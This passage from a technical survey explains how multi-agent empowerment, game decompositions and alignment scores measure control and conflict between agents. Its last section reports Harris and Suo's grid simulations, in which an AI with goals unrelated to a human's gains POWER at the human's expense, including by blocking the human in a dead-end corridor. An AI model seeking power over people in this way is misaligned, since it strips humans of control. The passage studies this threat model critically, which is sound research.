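The total can rise if we count the signal's own information. Ana and Ben can make all three dial readings equally likely by matching their switches two times out of three, which raises their joint control from 1.5 to 1.585 bits. Coordination has a larger effect on a lamp that follows the switches when they agree and flickers at random when they don't, doubling the pair's control from half a bit to a full bit. Capdepuy and colleagues sampled from a grid of about 1.5 million small channels and found none where coordination more than doubled the total, but they did not prove that this always holds. The extra control is of little use to Ana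 or Ben individually, but it would help a single agent with two hands or a team that counts its influence collectively.

They sorted channels by the effect of coordination. Separate lights are non-interfering, because coordination adds nothing. The staircase light is weakly interfering, because coordination allows new ways of sharing the bit but doesn't change the total. The flickering lamp is strongly interfering, because coordination also raises the joint total.

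A small change in what agents can do may move them from one class to another. Capdepuy and colleagues put two agents side by side on a row of tiles, where they could not occupy the same tile. When each agent could only step left or right, they could collide but didn't interfere in this sense, because each of the four combinations of moves produced a different arrangement. Their total was 2 bits. Letting them also stand still raised the total to 2.5 bits, but several combinations now had the same result, and coordination could raise the total to 2.58. When they started two tiles apart with the same three actions, their total was 3.17 bits and they didn't interfere.

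These results cover a single step from a known starting point, after which both agents see everything. Over several steps, agents can also compete for positions that will give them more control.

### Competing for positions of control

Capdepuy's thesis has two examples in which agents take turns. In one, Ana and Ben stand outside a bathroom that holds one person. While it is empty, each can choose to go in or stay out, so each has 1 bit of empowerment. Once Ana is inside, she can stay or leave, but Ben can do nothing. Going in doesn't increase Ana's empowerment but does secure it, so a selfish empowerment maximiser would prefer to be inside.

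If the bathroom is replaced with a well that nobody can climb out of without help, the person inside has no empowerment and the person outside still has 1 bit, so both now prefer to stay out. But if Ben has already fallen in, Ana gains no empowerment by rescuing him, because she has 1 bit either way.

Capdepuy also let two agents, Ana and Ben, act at the same time in a world with two states. Ana's action mostly determines what comes next in her state, and Ben's does in his. Suppose they are in Ana's state and she is trying to stay there. Ben can pick an action that raises the chance of moving to his state from 20% to 30%. That action also makes the effects of Ana's two options more similar, which cuts her control in that state from 0.28 to 0.12 bits. Ana can do the same to Ben in his state. At the only equilibrium Capdepuy found, each agent averages about 0.06 bits of control, although 0.15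 each was possible.

He describes this as close to a zero-sum game. The numbers fit a prisoner's dilemma better, because the total would more than double if both agents held back, but each gains by no longer doing so. In a second world, where both agents have more control in the same state, he found four equilibria, worth between 0.16 and 0.50 bits to each agent. Sharing a preferred state therefore did not guarantee the best result.

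In a 2013 review of this work, Salge and colleagues distinguished situations that resemble zero-sum games, those where all agents end up with high empowerment when each selfishly maximises its own, and those that settle into more complex equilibria. They wrote that there was not yet a fully formal categorisation.

*Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (Abel, Bowling and colleagues, 2025) defines an agent's plasticity as the influence of its observations on its actions. If Ana and Ben do nothing but exchange signals, her empowerment equals his plasticity, since both measure how far her signals shape his. If he ignores her signals, she has no empowerment. The information shared between their two streams of signals is the sum of what flows from Ana to Ben and what flows from Ben to Ana. Abel and colleagues use this split to derive an upper limit on the sum of an agent's empowerment and plasticity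 over the same stretch of time, which therefore also limits how much Ana and Ben can influence each other in total. For example, if Ben's last message fully determines Ana's reply, she has no choice about what to say.

The theorem sets a maximum for the agents' total influence over each other but doesn't fix that total, so both can sometimes gain. For example, two people who ignore each other have no mutual influence, and both can gain some by starting to listen. The theorem also concerns influence over each other's signals, so it doesn't determine who controls a light or a corridor.

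### Other agents' actions as noise

On the staircase, Ana and Ben watch the same light, but more often each person mainly wants to control their own future, and the other's actions disturb it. Engineers model this as an interference channel, in which each sender has its own receiver, which also picks up the other senders' signals, as when two couples talk at adjacent tables. *Lecture Notes on Network Information Theory* (El Gamal and Kim, 2010) listed the multiple-access channel, where senders share one receiver, as solved and the interference channel as open in general.

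Shah, Polani and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, use this channel to compute empowerment for agents that move continuously and affect each other physically. They first predict what would happen if no agent acted, then calculate how a small push by each agent, at each moment up to a chosen horizon, would change every agent's future. The matrix F_nm holds the effect of agent m's pushes on the part of agent n's future that n can sense.

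Next, they imagine each agent trying out random pushes from a bell-shaped distribution. The covariance matrix S_n describes how large these pushes are and in which directions they go, and a budget limits their total size. Other agents' pushes add to the noise N_n in agent n's own sensors:

$$\Sigma_n = N_n+\sum_{m\ne n}F_{nm}S_mF_{nm}^{\top},\qquad
\mathcal{E}_n=\tfrac12\log_2\frac{\left|F_{nn}S_nF_{nn}^{\top}+\Sigma_n\right|}{\left|\Sigma_n\right|}.$$

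The vertical bars denote determinants. When there is only one direction to push in, the second formula reduces to half the logarithm of one plus the ratio of signal to noise. If Ana's pushes have a strength of 15 and the sensor noise is 1, she has 2 bits. If Ben's pushes add 4 to the noise, she has 1 bit.

When an agent can push in several directions and everyone else's pushes are fixed, the best way to divide its budget is called water-filling. It works like pouring water into a tank with an uneven floor. Each part of the floor represents a direction, and its height is the noise in that direction relative to how strongly the agent's pushes register. The water fills the low places first and settles at one level, and its depth at each place is the effort the agent should spend in that direction.

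But Ana's effort raises the floor of Ben's tank, and his raises hers. In iterative water-filling, they therefore take turns recalculating, each choosing the best response to what the other is currently doing, until neither changes anything and they are at a Nash equilibrium. *Asynchronous Iterative Waterfilling for Gaussian Frequency-Selective Interference Channels* (2008) makes the same connection for radio users, each of whom satisfies the water-filling condition at every pure equilibrium.

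Suppose Ana and Ben row two boats joined by a rope. Each has 3 units of effort to divide between controlling their boat's heading and its speed. Ana's own noise is 1 for heading and 2 for speed, and Ben's is 2 for heading and 1 for speed. Half the effort either puts into heading reaches the other as noise in heading, and the same goes for speed.

| Turn | Noise faced (heading, speed) | Best division of effort (heading, speed) |
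|---|---|---|
| Ana, with Ben still idle | 1, 2 | 2, 1 |
| Ben | 3, 1.5 | 0.75, 2.25 |
| Ana | 1.38, 3.13 | 2.38, 0.63 |
| Ben | 3.19, 1.31 | 0.56, 2.44 |
| Ana, in the end | 1.25, 3.25 | 2.5, 0.5 |
| Ben, in the end | 3.25, 1.25 | 0.5, 2.5 |

Ana and Ben drift towards a division of labour without discussing it. At the equilibrium each has 0.90 bits. If Ana worked only on heading and Ben only on speed, each would have 1 bit, but then either could gain slightly by putting a little effort back into the other's task.

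Convergence to a single equilibrium is guaranteed only under conditions that broadly require the agents not to disturb each other too strongly. Treating other agents as pure noise can also understate how much control an agent has. *The Gaussian Multiuser Channel Capacity Region* (Cioffi, 2026) gives a construction for channels with noise that follows a bell curve, in which a receiver may decode part of the other sender's message and remove it from the received signal. Ana would do something similar if she learned to predict Ben's strokes and allow for them.

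The random pushes are hypothetical and serve only to measure empowerment. When Shah and colleagues simulate behaviour, an "egoistic" agent assumes that everyone else does nothing at that moment and takes the action that gives it the highest empowerment in the next state. An "altruistic" agent does the same for another agent's empowerment. The calculation then starts again from the new state.

### Pendulums and flocks

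In the first simulation, two agents each apply a turning force to the hinge of their own pendulum, and an elastic tendon joins the pendulums' tips. Each agent senses only its own angle. An upright pendulum is valuable to an empowerment maximiser because a small push near the balance point makes a large difference to where the pendulum goes.

When both agents were egoistic and one was much stronger, the stronger one tended to swing up and stay upright, while the tendon restricted the weaker one. When their strengths were similar, both could stand upright at once. Each then had high empowerment, though generally less than a dominant agent had in an unequal pair. Below a maximum torque of about 0.5, in the simulation's units, neither got up. The agents weren't rewarded for dominance or cooperation, so the difference came from their strengths and the tendon between them.

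Shah and colleagues then made the right-hand agent altruistic towards the left-hand one, which remained egoistic. The left-hand agent reached the upright position over a much wider range of strengths, including some at which it could not have got up under egoistic control. Giving the right-hand agent more torque widened the range further. However, the right-hand agent's objective did not include its own empowerment.

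The second simulation used a flock of 125 agents moving at constant speed. By default, each agent turned towards the average heading of its neighbours, as in Vicsek's standard physical model of flocking. With nothing else acting on them, the agents soon all travelled in the same direction, and their average empowerment fell steadily because the group's influence left each agent with less control over its heading.

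Shah and colleagues then let each agent adjust its turning to maximise its own empowerment. The group's average empowerment stayed much higher than when agents followed the crowd. The flock split into two streams moving in opposite directions, rather than scattering at random, though no one had told the agents to form streams.

This result depends on what the agents sense. Shah and colleagues compare it with earlier work by Charlesworth and Turner, whose agents tried to keep many different future views open. Those agents flocked together and aligned, although the objectives in the two studies are closely related. The two streams therefore don't show that empowerment maximisers generally avoid consensus.

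In a flock of 100, one agent was egoistic and the other 99 maximised that agent's empowerment. The egoistic agent gained empowerment and moved against the rest of the flock, who aligned with each other. Shah and colleagues interpret this as the group giving up its own freedom of direction so that one member can move differently. In the default flock, alignment went with falling empowerment, which supports that interpretation.

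### Lowering another agent's control on purpose

The strong pendulum restricted the weak one as a side effect. In *New And Surprising Ways to Be Mean*, Guckelsberger, Salge and Togelius (2018) made such restriction a goal. They wanted computer-game opponents that could adapt to new rules without a programmer anticipating every situation.

Their method needs a further quantity, transfer empowerment, which is the capacity of the channel from one agent's actions to *another* agent's future sensor readings. It measures how much Ana could affect what Ben perceives, whereas her ordinary empowerment measures how much she could affect what she perceives herself. The opponent chooses the action a with the highest value of

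$$\alpha_A\,\mathbb{E}[\mathfrak{E}^{A}]+\alpha_P\,\mathbb{E}[\mathfrak{E}^{P}]+\alpha_T\,\mathbb{E}[\mathfrak{E}^{T}],$$

where the terms are the opponent's expected empowerment, the player's, and the transfer empowerment from opponent to player. By default the weights were 0.5, −0.5 and 0.1, with a lookahead of three steps. The small positive weight on transfer empowerment keeps the opponent close enough to interfere later. With a positive weight on the player's empowerment, the same scheme had earlier produced helpful companions. (An assistant that maximises only its user's empowerment gives everyone else a weight of zero.)

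Guckelsberger and colleagues put the opponent and player on a platform surrounded by lava. Lava drained a character's health, and low health made the character's actions more likely to fail. The opponent blocked the player's way when it could only move. When the researchers also let it push, it shoved the player into the lava and blocked the way back.

They then gave the opponent the ability to heal the player. It still pushed the player into the lava, but healed them just before they died, leaving them too weak to get back to the platform. The opponent could continue to affect a living player, which added to its own empowerment, while the player's empowerment stayed low. When the researchers reduced the weight on the opponent's own empowerment, it let the player die. An agent can therefore keep someone alive, or within reach, while taking away almost all their control.

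These demonstrations used a few hand-built levels and did not measure how often each behaviour occurred. The opponent also assumed the player chose actions at random, so the experiments provide little evidence of how it would fare against a player it expected to resist.

### What the linear approximation leaves out

The dungeon program checked every possible action sequence, which takes too much computation as the lookahead grows. Shah and colleagues avoid this by assuming that a small push has an effect proportional to its size. This assumption works for a pendulum over a short time, but not for a door that stays shut until someone pushes hard enough.

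Within each calculation, the approximation also treats Ben's actions as adding noise to Ana's future without changing what her own actions can do. If he is about to lock her door, the calculation doesn't include the loss until the system reaches a state where the lock matters. The agents also plan their pushes in advance, without reacting to what they see along the way. Treating others as noise leaves out promises, threats and agreements to take turns.

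The staircase light is an extreme case. Each switch position can be written as −1 or 1, with the light off when the product of the two is 1 and on when it is −1. If both switches could also rest at 0, moving only one of them from there would leave the product at 0. A linear approximation around that point would therefore give Ana and Ben no control, either separately or together, even though their switches completely determine the light.

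## Measuring how much of a game is conflict

Agents can interfere with each other whether or not their goals conflict. In most general-sum games, their goals partly conflict. To measure how much, some researchers split the payoffs into shared and opposed parts and measure the size of each. Others compute a single alignment score.

### A shared part and an opposed part

Every two-player game is the sum of a common-payoff game and a zero-sum game. If Ana's payoff in some outcome is u_A and Ben's is u_B, then

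$$(u_A,\,u_B)=\Big(\frac{u_A+u_B}{2},\ \frac{u_A+u_B}{2}\Big)+\Big(\frac{u_A-u_B}{2},\ -\frac{u_A-u_B}{2}\Big).$$

A two-player game can be split into a common-payoff game, where both players get the average of their original payoffs, and a zero-sum game, where one player gets half the difference between those payoffs and the other loses the same amount. *Cooperative Equilibrium* (2014) recounts Kalai and Kalai's observation that this is the only such split.

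Take the lunch game in which Ana and Ben both want to meet but she prefers the east room and he prefers the west.

| Outcome | Payoffs (Ana, Ben) | Shared part | Opposed part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both east | 2, 1 | 1.5, 1.5 | 0.5, −0.5 |
| Different rooms | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Both west | 1, 2 | 1.5, 1.5 | −0.5, 0.5 |

The shared and opposed parts are perpendicular, so their squared sizes add up to the squared size of the whole game. In the lunch game, the squared payoffs sum to 10, with 9 from the shared part and 1 from the opposed part, so by this measure the game is 10% conflict.

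Kalai and Kalai used the split to work out what two players should each get if they can pay each other. Their "coco value" takes the highest payoff in the shared part, then adds the value of the opposed part for one player and subtracts it for the other. In Ana and Ben's game, the highest shared payoff is 1.5. The opposed part is worth 0, because in it Ana would go east and Ben would go west. Each should therefore get 1.5, which they can arrange by meeting in the east room and having Ana pay Ben half a point.

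### Payoffs that affect nobody's choice

Suppose Ana and Ben each decide whether to bring an umbrella. Each gets 1 for bringing one and −1 for leaving it at home, whatever the other does. If only Ana brings one, the payoffs are 1 and −1, which belong entirely to the opposed part. Over the whole game, the squared payoffs sum to 4 in each part, so the simple split counts this game as half conflict, even though neither player affects the other.

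In *Flows and Decompositions of Games* (2010), Candogan, Menache and colleagues use a game with these payoffs to argue for a different decomposition. They object that the simple split mixes payoffs that affect choices with payoffs that don't. If Ana got an extra point whenever Ben went east, she would be glad when he did, but she would have no new reason to go anywhere herself. The paper calls such payoffs nonstrategic. Adding them to a game changes the simple split without changing what anyone should do.

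Subtracting a player's average payoff over their own options, with the other player's choice held fixed, removes them. *Strategic Decompositions of Normal Form Games* (Hwang and Rey-Bellet, 2018) divides what remains into three parts. Together with the part removed, the four parts of the lunch game are as follows, with Ana's payoff first.

| Part | Both east | Ana east, Ben west | Ana west, Ben east | Both west |
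|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normalised common interest | 0.75, 0.75 | −0.75, −0.75 | −0.75, −0.75 | 0.75, 0.75 |
| Normalised zero-sum | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Own choice | 0.25, −0.25 | 0.25, 0.25 | −0.25, −0.25 | −0.25, 0.25 |
| Nonstrategic | 1, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 1, 1 | 0.5, 1 |
| Total | 2, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

The zero-sum row is empty because Ana and Ben's disagreement about where to eat is in the two rows below it. The own-choice part gives Ana a reason to go east and Ben a reason to go west, whatever the other does. Hwang and Rey-Bellet call this part "zero-sum equivalent potential", because adding nonstrategic payoffs can turn it into either a zero-sum game or a common-payoff game. The own-choice part also explains the lunch game's third equilibrium. With the common-interest part alone, Ana and Ben would each toss a fair coin in that equilibrium. Adding the own-choice part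 makes each of them choose their favourite room two times out of three.

Candogan and colleagues split a game into three parts. They keep the nonstrategic part, combine the common-interest and own-choice parts into a *potential* part, and call the remainder the *harmonic* part. The harmonic part matches Hwang and Rey-Bellet's zero-sum part when all players have the same number of options.

A potential assigns a number to each outcome. When a single player moves, that number changes by exactly as much as the player's payoff. In the lunch game, the potential is 2 when Ana and Ben meet in either room, 1 when each is alone in their own favourite room, and 0 when each is alone in the other's favourite. If they are meeting in the east room and Ana moves to the other room, she loses 2 points and the potential falls by 2. Players who each pursue their own payoff therefore behave as if they shared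 the goal of raising the potential.

Matching pennies has no potential. The loser of a round can always gain 2 points by turning over their coin. Four such turns produce gains totaling 8 points, so a potential would have to rise by 8. But it would also have to return to its starting value, because the coins are back where they started.

For two players with two options each, a quick test is to add each player's payoffs on one diagonal of the table and subtract those on the other. If the results are the same for both players, as in the lunch game, where both are 3, the game has no harmonic part. If the results sum to zero, as in matching pennies, where they are 4 and −4, the game has no normalised common-interest part.

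The potential and harmonic parts also differ in their equilibria. A potential game always has an equilibrium in which no player randomises, while a harmonic game almost never does. Candogan and colleagues consider their decomposition more natural for this reason, and because nonstrategic payoffs can't affect it.

### When a contest counts as shared

*Pointwise Convergence in Games with Conflicting Interest* (2025) describes players' interests as aligned in potential games and "inherently anti-aligned" in harmonic ones. This classification fits matching pennies but is a poor guide to whether people are in conflict.

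Suppose Ana and Ben can each take two coins from the other's coat. Each does better by taking them, whatever the other does, and if both do, they end up even. The game is zero-sum, because every coin one of them gains is a coin the other loses, but it is also a potential game with no harmonic part. Candogan and colleagues give an example of the same form. Taking the coins is worth 2 points to each player, as is bringing the umbrella, so the thieves have exactly the same incentives as the umbrella carriers. The games differ only in their nonstrategic payoffs, which include the harm of being robbed.

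*Priority Coordination Games* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) contains a larger example, in which eight vehicles meet at a junction without lights. Each vehicle announces a priority level, and where two paths cross, the vehicle with the higher level goes first, with a fixed rule for ties. The paths cross 16 times, and one vehicle has to wait at each crossing, so there are 16 waits whatever the vehicles announce. If a vehicle loses one point for each wait, the game is constant-sum, but its harmonic share is exactly one fifth. The rest is potential, mostly because a vehicle never loses by raising its own level.

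Lin and colleagues wanted to measure how much engineers miss when they replace such a game with a common objective, and one fifth is the right answer to that question. Reading it as the amount of conflict would wrongly suggest that a contest over who waits is mostly free of conflict. Lin and colleagues also proved that when every vehicle's path crosses every other's and there are at least three priority levels, no payoff based only on a vehicle's place in the queue can bring the harmonic share below 1/N for N vehicles.

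The nonstrategic part of a game can't change the equilibria, but it does affect how good they are for the players. Candogan and colleagues prove that changing this part alone can make the equilibria in which nobody randomises coincide with the outcomes that nobody could improve on without hurting somebody else. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, if defecting gains a player 1 point and makes the other lose 2, whatever the other does, that loss is entirely nonstrategic.

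So their decomposition predicts behaviour better, but the simple split keeps information about harm that theirs sets aside. The simple split can also help with prediction, once some irrelevant payoffs are removed. *Chaos of Learning Beyond Zero-sum and Coordination via Game Decompositions* (Cheung and Tao, 2020) studies players who use a standard learning rule that shifts weight towards options that have done well. In zero-sum games, tiny differences in where these players start grow exponentially. Cheung and Tao show that the opposed part of a game promotes this kind of chaos, the shared part counteracts it, and the two effects add up. They also identify the payoffs that contribute to neither effect. Two-player potential games act like common-payoff games with respect to this chaos, so the 10% of conflict in the lunch game has no effect on it.

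### Three scores for alignment

Stavrianos and Turner wanted a single number that would be highest for common-payoff games and lowest for constant-sum games, and hoped to connect it to their theorem about the scarcity of POWER. They tried the sum of the players' payoffs, the covariance of those payoffs, and a measure of their own. The table gives all three for the three versions of the lunch game, along with some related figures. The covariance and correlation figures are for players who each choose by tossing a coin.

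| | Both want to meet, no favourite room | Both want to meet, different favourites | Ana wants to meet, Ben doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest sum of payoffs | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Covariance | 0.25 | 0.44 | −0.25 |
| Correlation | 1 | 0.64 | −1 |
| Stavrianos and Turner's α | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Opposed share, simple split | 0% | 10% | 50% |
| Harmonic share of strategic payoffs | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The sum, u_A + u_B, measures how well the players do together. It is correctly constant in a constant-sum game, but in other games it depends on the size of the payoffs. The lunch game with different favourites scores higher than the one in which Ana and Ben agree completely, only because the first has bigger payoffs. An outcome worth 3 to Ana and nothing to Ben also scores the same as one worth 1.5 to each.

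Covariance measures whether the players do well at the same time:

$$\mathrm{Cov}(u_A,u_B)=\mathbb{E}[u_Au_B]-\mathbb{E}[u_A]\,\mathbb{E}[u_B].$$

The covariance has the right sign in all three games, and dividing it by the spread of each player's payoffs gives the correlation, which removes the effect of the stakes. But both measures depend on how people play. If Ana and Ben always meet in the east room, nothing varies and the covariance is zero, whichever version they are playing. If they take turns, meeting in the east on odd days and the west on even days, the covariance in the game with different favourites drops to −0.25 and the correlation to −1. Because they never miss each other, the only variation left is in whose favourite room they use, so better coordination makes their interests look opposed.

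*Cooperative Dilemmas in Rational Debate* (2025) uses a related measure, the rank correlation between two debaters' payoffs. The calculation first removes any option that is worse than another no matter what the opponent does. This keeps irrelevant outcomes from affecting the result, but it leaves the correlation undefined when each debater has only one option left. In a prisoner's dilemma, this step would remove cooperation, and with it the outcome both players prefer to mutual defection.

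Stavrianos and Turner's own measure comes from a pair of inequalities. For any outcome a,

$$\sum_i u_i(a)\ \le\ \max_{a'}\sum_i u_i(a')\ \le\ \sum_i\max_{a'}u_i(a').$$

On the left is the total that the players actually get. The middle term is the largest total they could get together, and on the right is the total if everybody could have their own favourite outcome at once. The first gap is a failure of coordination and the second a failure of alignment. (Adding up payoffs in this way needs a justification, and they appeal to Harsanyi's theorem.) Their score is minus the second gap:

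$$\alpha=\max_{a}\sum_i u_i(a)-\sum_i\max_{a}u_i(a).$$

When Ana and Ben have different favourites, the best total is 3 and the sum of the favourites is 4, so α is −1. In the equilibrium where they often miss each other, the expected total is only 4/3. This is 8/3 below the sum of the favourites, with 5/3 lost because they fail to coordinate and 1 because they want different things. The score is also 0 for the umbrella carriers and −4 for the thieves, two pairs that the harmonic share cannot distinguish.

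The main weakness of α is its scale. The game with different favourites gets the same −1 as the constant-sum game, and doubling everybody's payoffs would double the score. α also depends only on the best outcomes. Suppose lunch together on a roof terrace would be worth 10 to each player, but the door to the terrace is almost always locked. Lunch there is now everybody's favourite outcome, so α is 0, though the players disagree about the two rooms exactly as before. Stavrianos and Turner knew that a far-fetched outcome could greatly change the result, and didn't present α as the one true measure.

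### A score for a whole population

With many people, two of them may agree on one matter and clash on another. Kierans, Ghosh and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Misalignment Between Agents*, therefore start from goals within separate "problem areas". For any two goals g and g′, a number c(g, g′) between 0 and 1 gives the probability that they are incompatible. The misalignment of a population in one area is the probability that two members picked at random have incompatible goals. To allow for how much people care, each pair also gets a weight:

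$$M_p=\frac{1}{\text{number of pairs}}\sum_{\text{pairs }i,j}c(g_i,g_j)\sqrt{w_i\,w_j},$$

where w runs from 0 for indifference to 1 for the greatest concern. The overall score is the average over areas.

One case study by Kierans and colleagues involves a customer, a retailer and the retailer's recommender system. In grocery shopping, the customer wants convenience at a low price, the retailer wants profit, and the system maximises the value of the basket. Each pair has a conflict value of only 0.1, because quick suggestions of familiar items suit everyone. For household goods, the customer wants to avoid impulse buying, and the conflict values rise to 0.5 between customer and retailer, 0.9 between customer and system, and 0.3 between retailer and system. The retailer's goals differ slightly from the system's because the retailer wants to clear its stock.

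The scores are 0.09 for groceries, 0.42 for household goods and 0.26 overall. More than half of the household figure comes from the customer and the recommender system. A single verdict on whether the system is "aligned" would hide the difference between groceries and household goods.

The arithmetic is correct, but nearly all the information in the score comes from the conflict values, which Kierans and colleagues assigned to fit the story. For Ana and Ben alone, the score would be the conflict value somebody chose for them multiplied by a weight, so we can't use it to determine how much of the lunch game is conflict.

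The score also depends on which agents are counted. With a thousand identical customers in place of one, the household score falls from 0.42 to about 0.002, because almost every random pair now consists of two customers who want the same thing. Each customer still faces the same retailer and system. Kierans and colleagues mention that later work could drop the assumption that all agents are equally likely to be picked, but advise against it on grounds of fairness. They list hierarchy and "power dynamics between agents" among the things their model leaves out.

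### One steering wheel

Every measure so far uses payoffs or goals, and none depends on who is in charge. Suppose Ana and Ben are in a car approaching a fork, with the beach to the left and the town to the right. Both want to go to the beach, and each gets 1 if they arrive and 0 otherwise. The opposed part of the game is zero, as are the harmonic part, α and the population score. But the car has only one steering wheel, and whoever holds it decides where both go, so one can gain control only if the other loses it.

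In the reverse case, Ana and Ben each have a car and can drive to either of two towns. Ana gets 1 if they end up in the same town, and Ben gets 1 if they don't. This is the constant-sum lunch game with cars, so their payoffs conflict completely. But each controls their own car whatever the other does.

The measures of influence differ in which of these conflicts they detect. In the first case in the table below, Ana is driving to the beach. In the second, both players choose at random. For POWER and goal-attainment power, each person's possible goals are the places their own car might go.

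| Measure | One car: Ana driving, Ben passenger | Two cars: Ana, Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Empowerment | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Effective empowerment | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |
| POWER averaged over possible goals | 0.67, 0.50 | 0.67, 0.67 |
| Goal-attainment power | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Multi-player POWER with their actual payoffs | 1, 1 | 0.5, 0.5 |

Empowerment, goal-attainment power and POWER averaged over goals all show that there is only one steering wheel, since Ana's and Ben's figures would swap if Ben took over the driving. Effective empowerment does not show this, because Ana always turns left, so her actions carry no information and both figures would stay at zero if Ben drove instead.

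Multi-player POWER also misses it when it uses only Ana's and Ben's actual payoffs. Ben scores 1 as a passenger because Ana is already taking him where he wants to go. In the second case, however, it is the only measure in the table that detects the conflict, with two scores that add up to the constant. Researchers can also look for rivalry over influence directly by checking whether one agent's POWER tends to fall where another's rises.

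The result for two cars depends on what counts as an outcome. If the outcome is whether the cars end up in the same town, they work like the two switches of the staircase light, and neither driver has any control when both choose at random.

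## Why a human and an AI with unrelated goals can compete for influence

Ana and Ben, in the car with one steering wheel, wanted the same thing but could not both be in control. Two parties' goals can also be unrelated, so that knowing what one wants doesn't help predict what the other wants. Edouard Harris and Simon Suo (2022), in *Instrumental convergence*, simulated this case with a human and an AI on small grids. In most situations where the AI had more POWER, the human had less. Instrumental convergence is the idea that agents with very different final goals will want many of the same means, such as money or freedom of movement.

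### The human learns first

POWER is the payoff an agent could expect, averaged over many possible goals. It is hard to define for two agents that act over many steps, because each agent's best policy depends on the other's and there may be several equilibria with different payoffs. Harris and Suo avoided this problem by having the agents learn one after the other.

They drew two reward functions at random, one for the human and one for the AI. The human learned the best policy for its own rewards while the AI moved at random, as if it were part of nature. Harris and Suo then froze the human's policy, and the AI learned the best policy for its rewards against a human it could predict exactly. Finally, they calculated what each agent would collect from every starting position, and averaged the results over many pairs of reward functions. The human's POWER in situation s is

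$$\mathrm{POWER}_H(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{R_H,R_A}\big[V_H(s;\pi_H,\pi_A)-R_H(s)\big],$$

where V_H is the discounted total that the human receives when both follow the policies they learned. Swapping H and A gives the AI's POWER.

The order of learning reflects an assumption about speed. People learn much faster than evolution changes their surroundings, so nature is effectively fixed while they learn. A powerful AI might learn so much faster than people that their behavior would be effectively fixed while it learns. As a result, only the AI plays a best response. The human's POWER measures the reward the human still gets from its old policy after the AI has adapted to it, which may be well below the most the human could get.

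### Nine cells

The first grid had three rows of three cells. Each agent could step to a neighbouring cell or stay put, and the two could share a cell or pass through each other. Each agent could be in any of the nine cells, so there were 81 joint positions.

When both agents had the same reward function, their POWER was equal in every position, with a correlation of 1. This follows from the definitions, since the two always collect the same rewards at the same time. The human had slightly more POWER when the AI was in the centre and the human was in a corner (0.921) than when their places were reversed (0.914), because an AI that shared the human's goals and had adapted to the human's habits could make better use of the central cell.

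When the reward functions were independent, the correlation between the agents' POWER was about −0.5. The human now had the most POWER when it was in the centre and the AI was in a corner. Harris and Suo call this pattern "instrumental misalignment-by-default". The correlation was negative mainly because the AI's being in the centre raised its own POWER and lowered the human's. The human's position hardly affected the AI's POWER.

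They also measured how similar the goals had to be for the conflict to disappear. With probability β, both agents got the same reward function, and otherwise each got an independent one, which makes β the correlation between their rewards. The correlation between their POWER rose steadily with β and reached zero when β was about 0.2.

### A maze with a dead end

The next grid was a maze of 31 cells, with 961 joint positions. All goals were independent. Harris and Suo varied how far ahead the agents planned, using a discount factor of 0.1 for short-sighted agents and 0.99 for far-sighted agents. They also tried a rule against sharing a cell, which let one agent block the other. The table shows the correlation between the human's POWER and the AI's.

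| | Agents can share a cell | Agents cannot share a cell |
|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| Far-sighted | −0.32 | −0.45 |

The rule lessened the conflict between short-sighted agents. Under it, agents in neighbouring cells got in each other's way, so both had less POWER there and shared an interest in keeping apart. In one position with the agents side by side, the rule lowered the human's POWER from 0.680 to 0.640. In another, where they were further apart, it lowered the human's POWER only from 0.653 to 0.651.

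The rule made the conflict between far-sighted agents worse. The maze had a dead-end corridor in its upper right corner, and an AI standing near the entrance could keep the human from leaving. The AI's POWER was highest in exactly the positions where it could do this, and the human's was low there. Harris and Suo noticed that the AI's advantage appeared rather abruptly once the discount factor passed about 0.9, though they did not publish those runs.

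Without blocking, far-sighted agents were in less conflict than short-sighted ones, and with blocking, the two correlations were the same. The table therefore doesn't show that far-sighted agents are generally more competitive.

### Where the conflict comes from

The agents competed even in the grids without blocking, where neither could obstruct the other's movement, because Harris and Suo drew a separate reward for every *joint* position. The human might get 0.9 for standing in a corner while the AI is in the centre, and 0.1 for standing in the same corner once the AI has moved one cell. Every step the AI takes therefore replaces the human's reward for every cell.

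The effect appears even with a single move. Suppose Ana can go to either of two rooms, and her reward for each combination of her room and the AI's position is a random number between 0 and 1. If the AI can only stay where it is, she picks the better of two rewards, and her expected reward is 0.67.

When the AI can choose between two positions, Ana still plans as if it will move at random, so she picks the room with the better average reward over the AI's positions. Averages vary less than single rewards, so choosing between them gains her less, and she expects only 0.62. The AI's POWER rises from 0.50 to 0.67, and would be the same if Ana had ten rooms. This explains why the simulation results are lopsided.

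The next table shows what happens to Ana's POWER under other assumptions.

| Assumption | AI has one position | AI has two positions |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated goals, as in the simulations | 0.67 | 0.62 |
| The AI has the same goals as Ana | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| Ana cares only which room she is in | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Ana foresees how the AI will respond to each choice | 0.67 | 0.67 |

The same arithmetic gives results close to those from the maze. An agent has three options in a corridor cell and four at a junction, counting staying put. If the human has four options, moving the AI from a corridor to a junction should lower the human's POWER from about 0.67 to 0.65. In the maze, with short-sighted agents that could share a cell, such a move lowered it from 0.680 to 0.653.

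The last two rows show how much the correlation depends on the set-up. If each agent's rewards depended only on its own cell, the agents in the grids without blocking would not affect each other, and the correlation would be exactly zero. Harris and Suo pointed out in a footnote that the AI's moves reshuffle the human's rewards, but didn't publish a comparison without this feature. Some dependence of this kind is realistic, since people care what the machines around them do, but in these grids the human cares as much about the AI's location as about the human's own.

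A human who could adapt would lose less. Holding the human's policy fixed may suit a world in which AI changes faster than anyone can respond, but it doesn't describe two parties who learn at similar speeds. The model also assumes that the AI can predict the human exactly, which rules out competition caused by the AI's uncertainty. For example, two builders who want the same house might each hoard materials because neither trusts the other to finish it.

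The threshold of 0.2 needs similar caution. It means that the two agents have identical goals one time in five and unrelated goals the rest of the time, which is a strange way to model slightly similar goals. With this kind of mixing, the AI's extra position in Ana's example stops hurting her at 0.3. Harris and Suo warn that the shape of their curve depends strongly on the mixing method, and that even when rewards are highly correlated, the outcome can be disastrous if what the AI wants most is among the things the human wants least.

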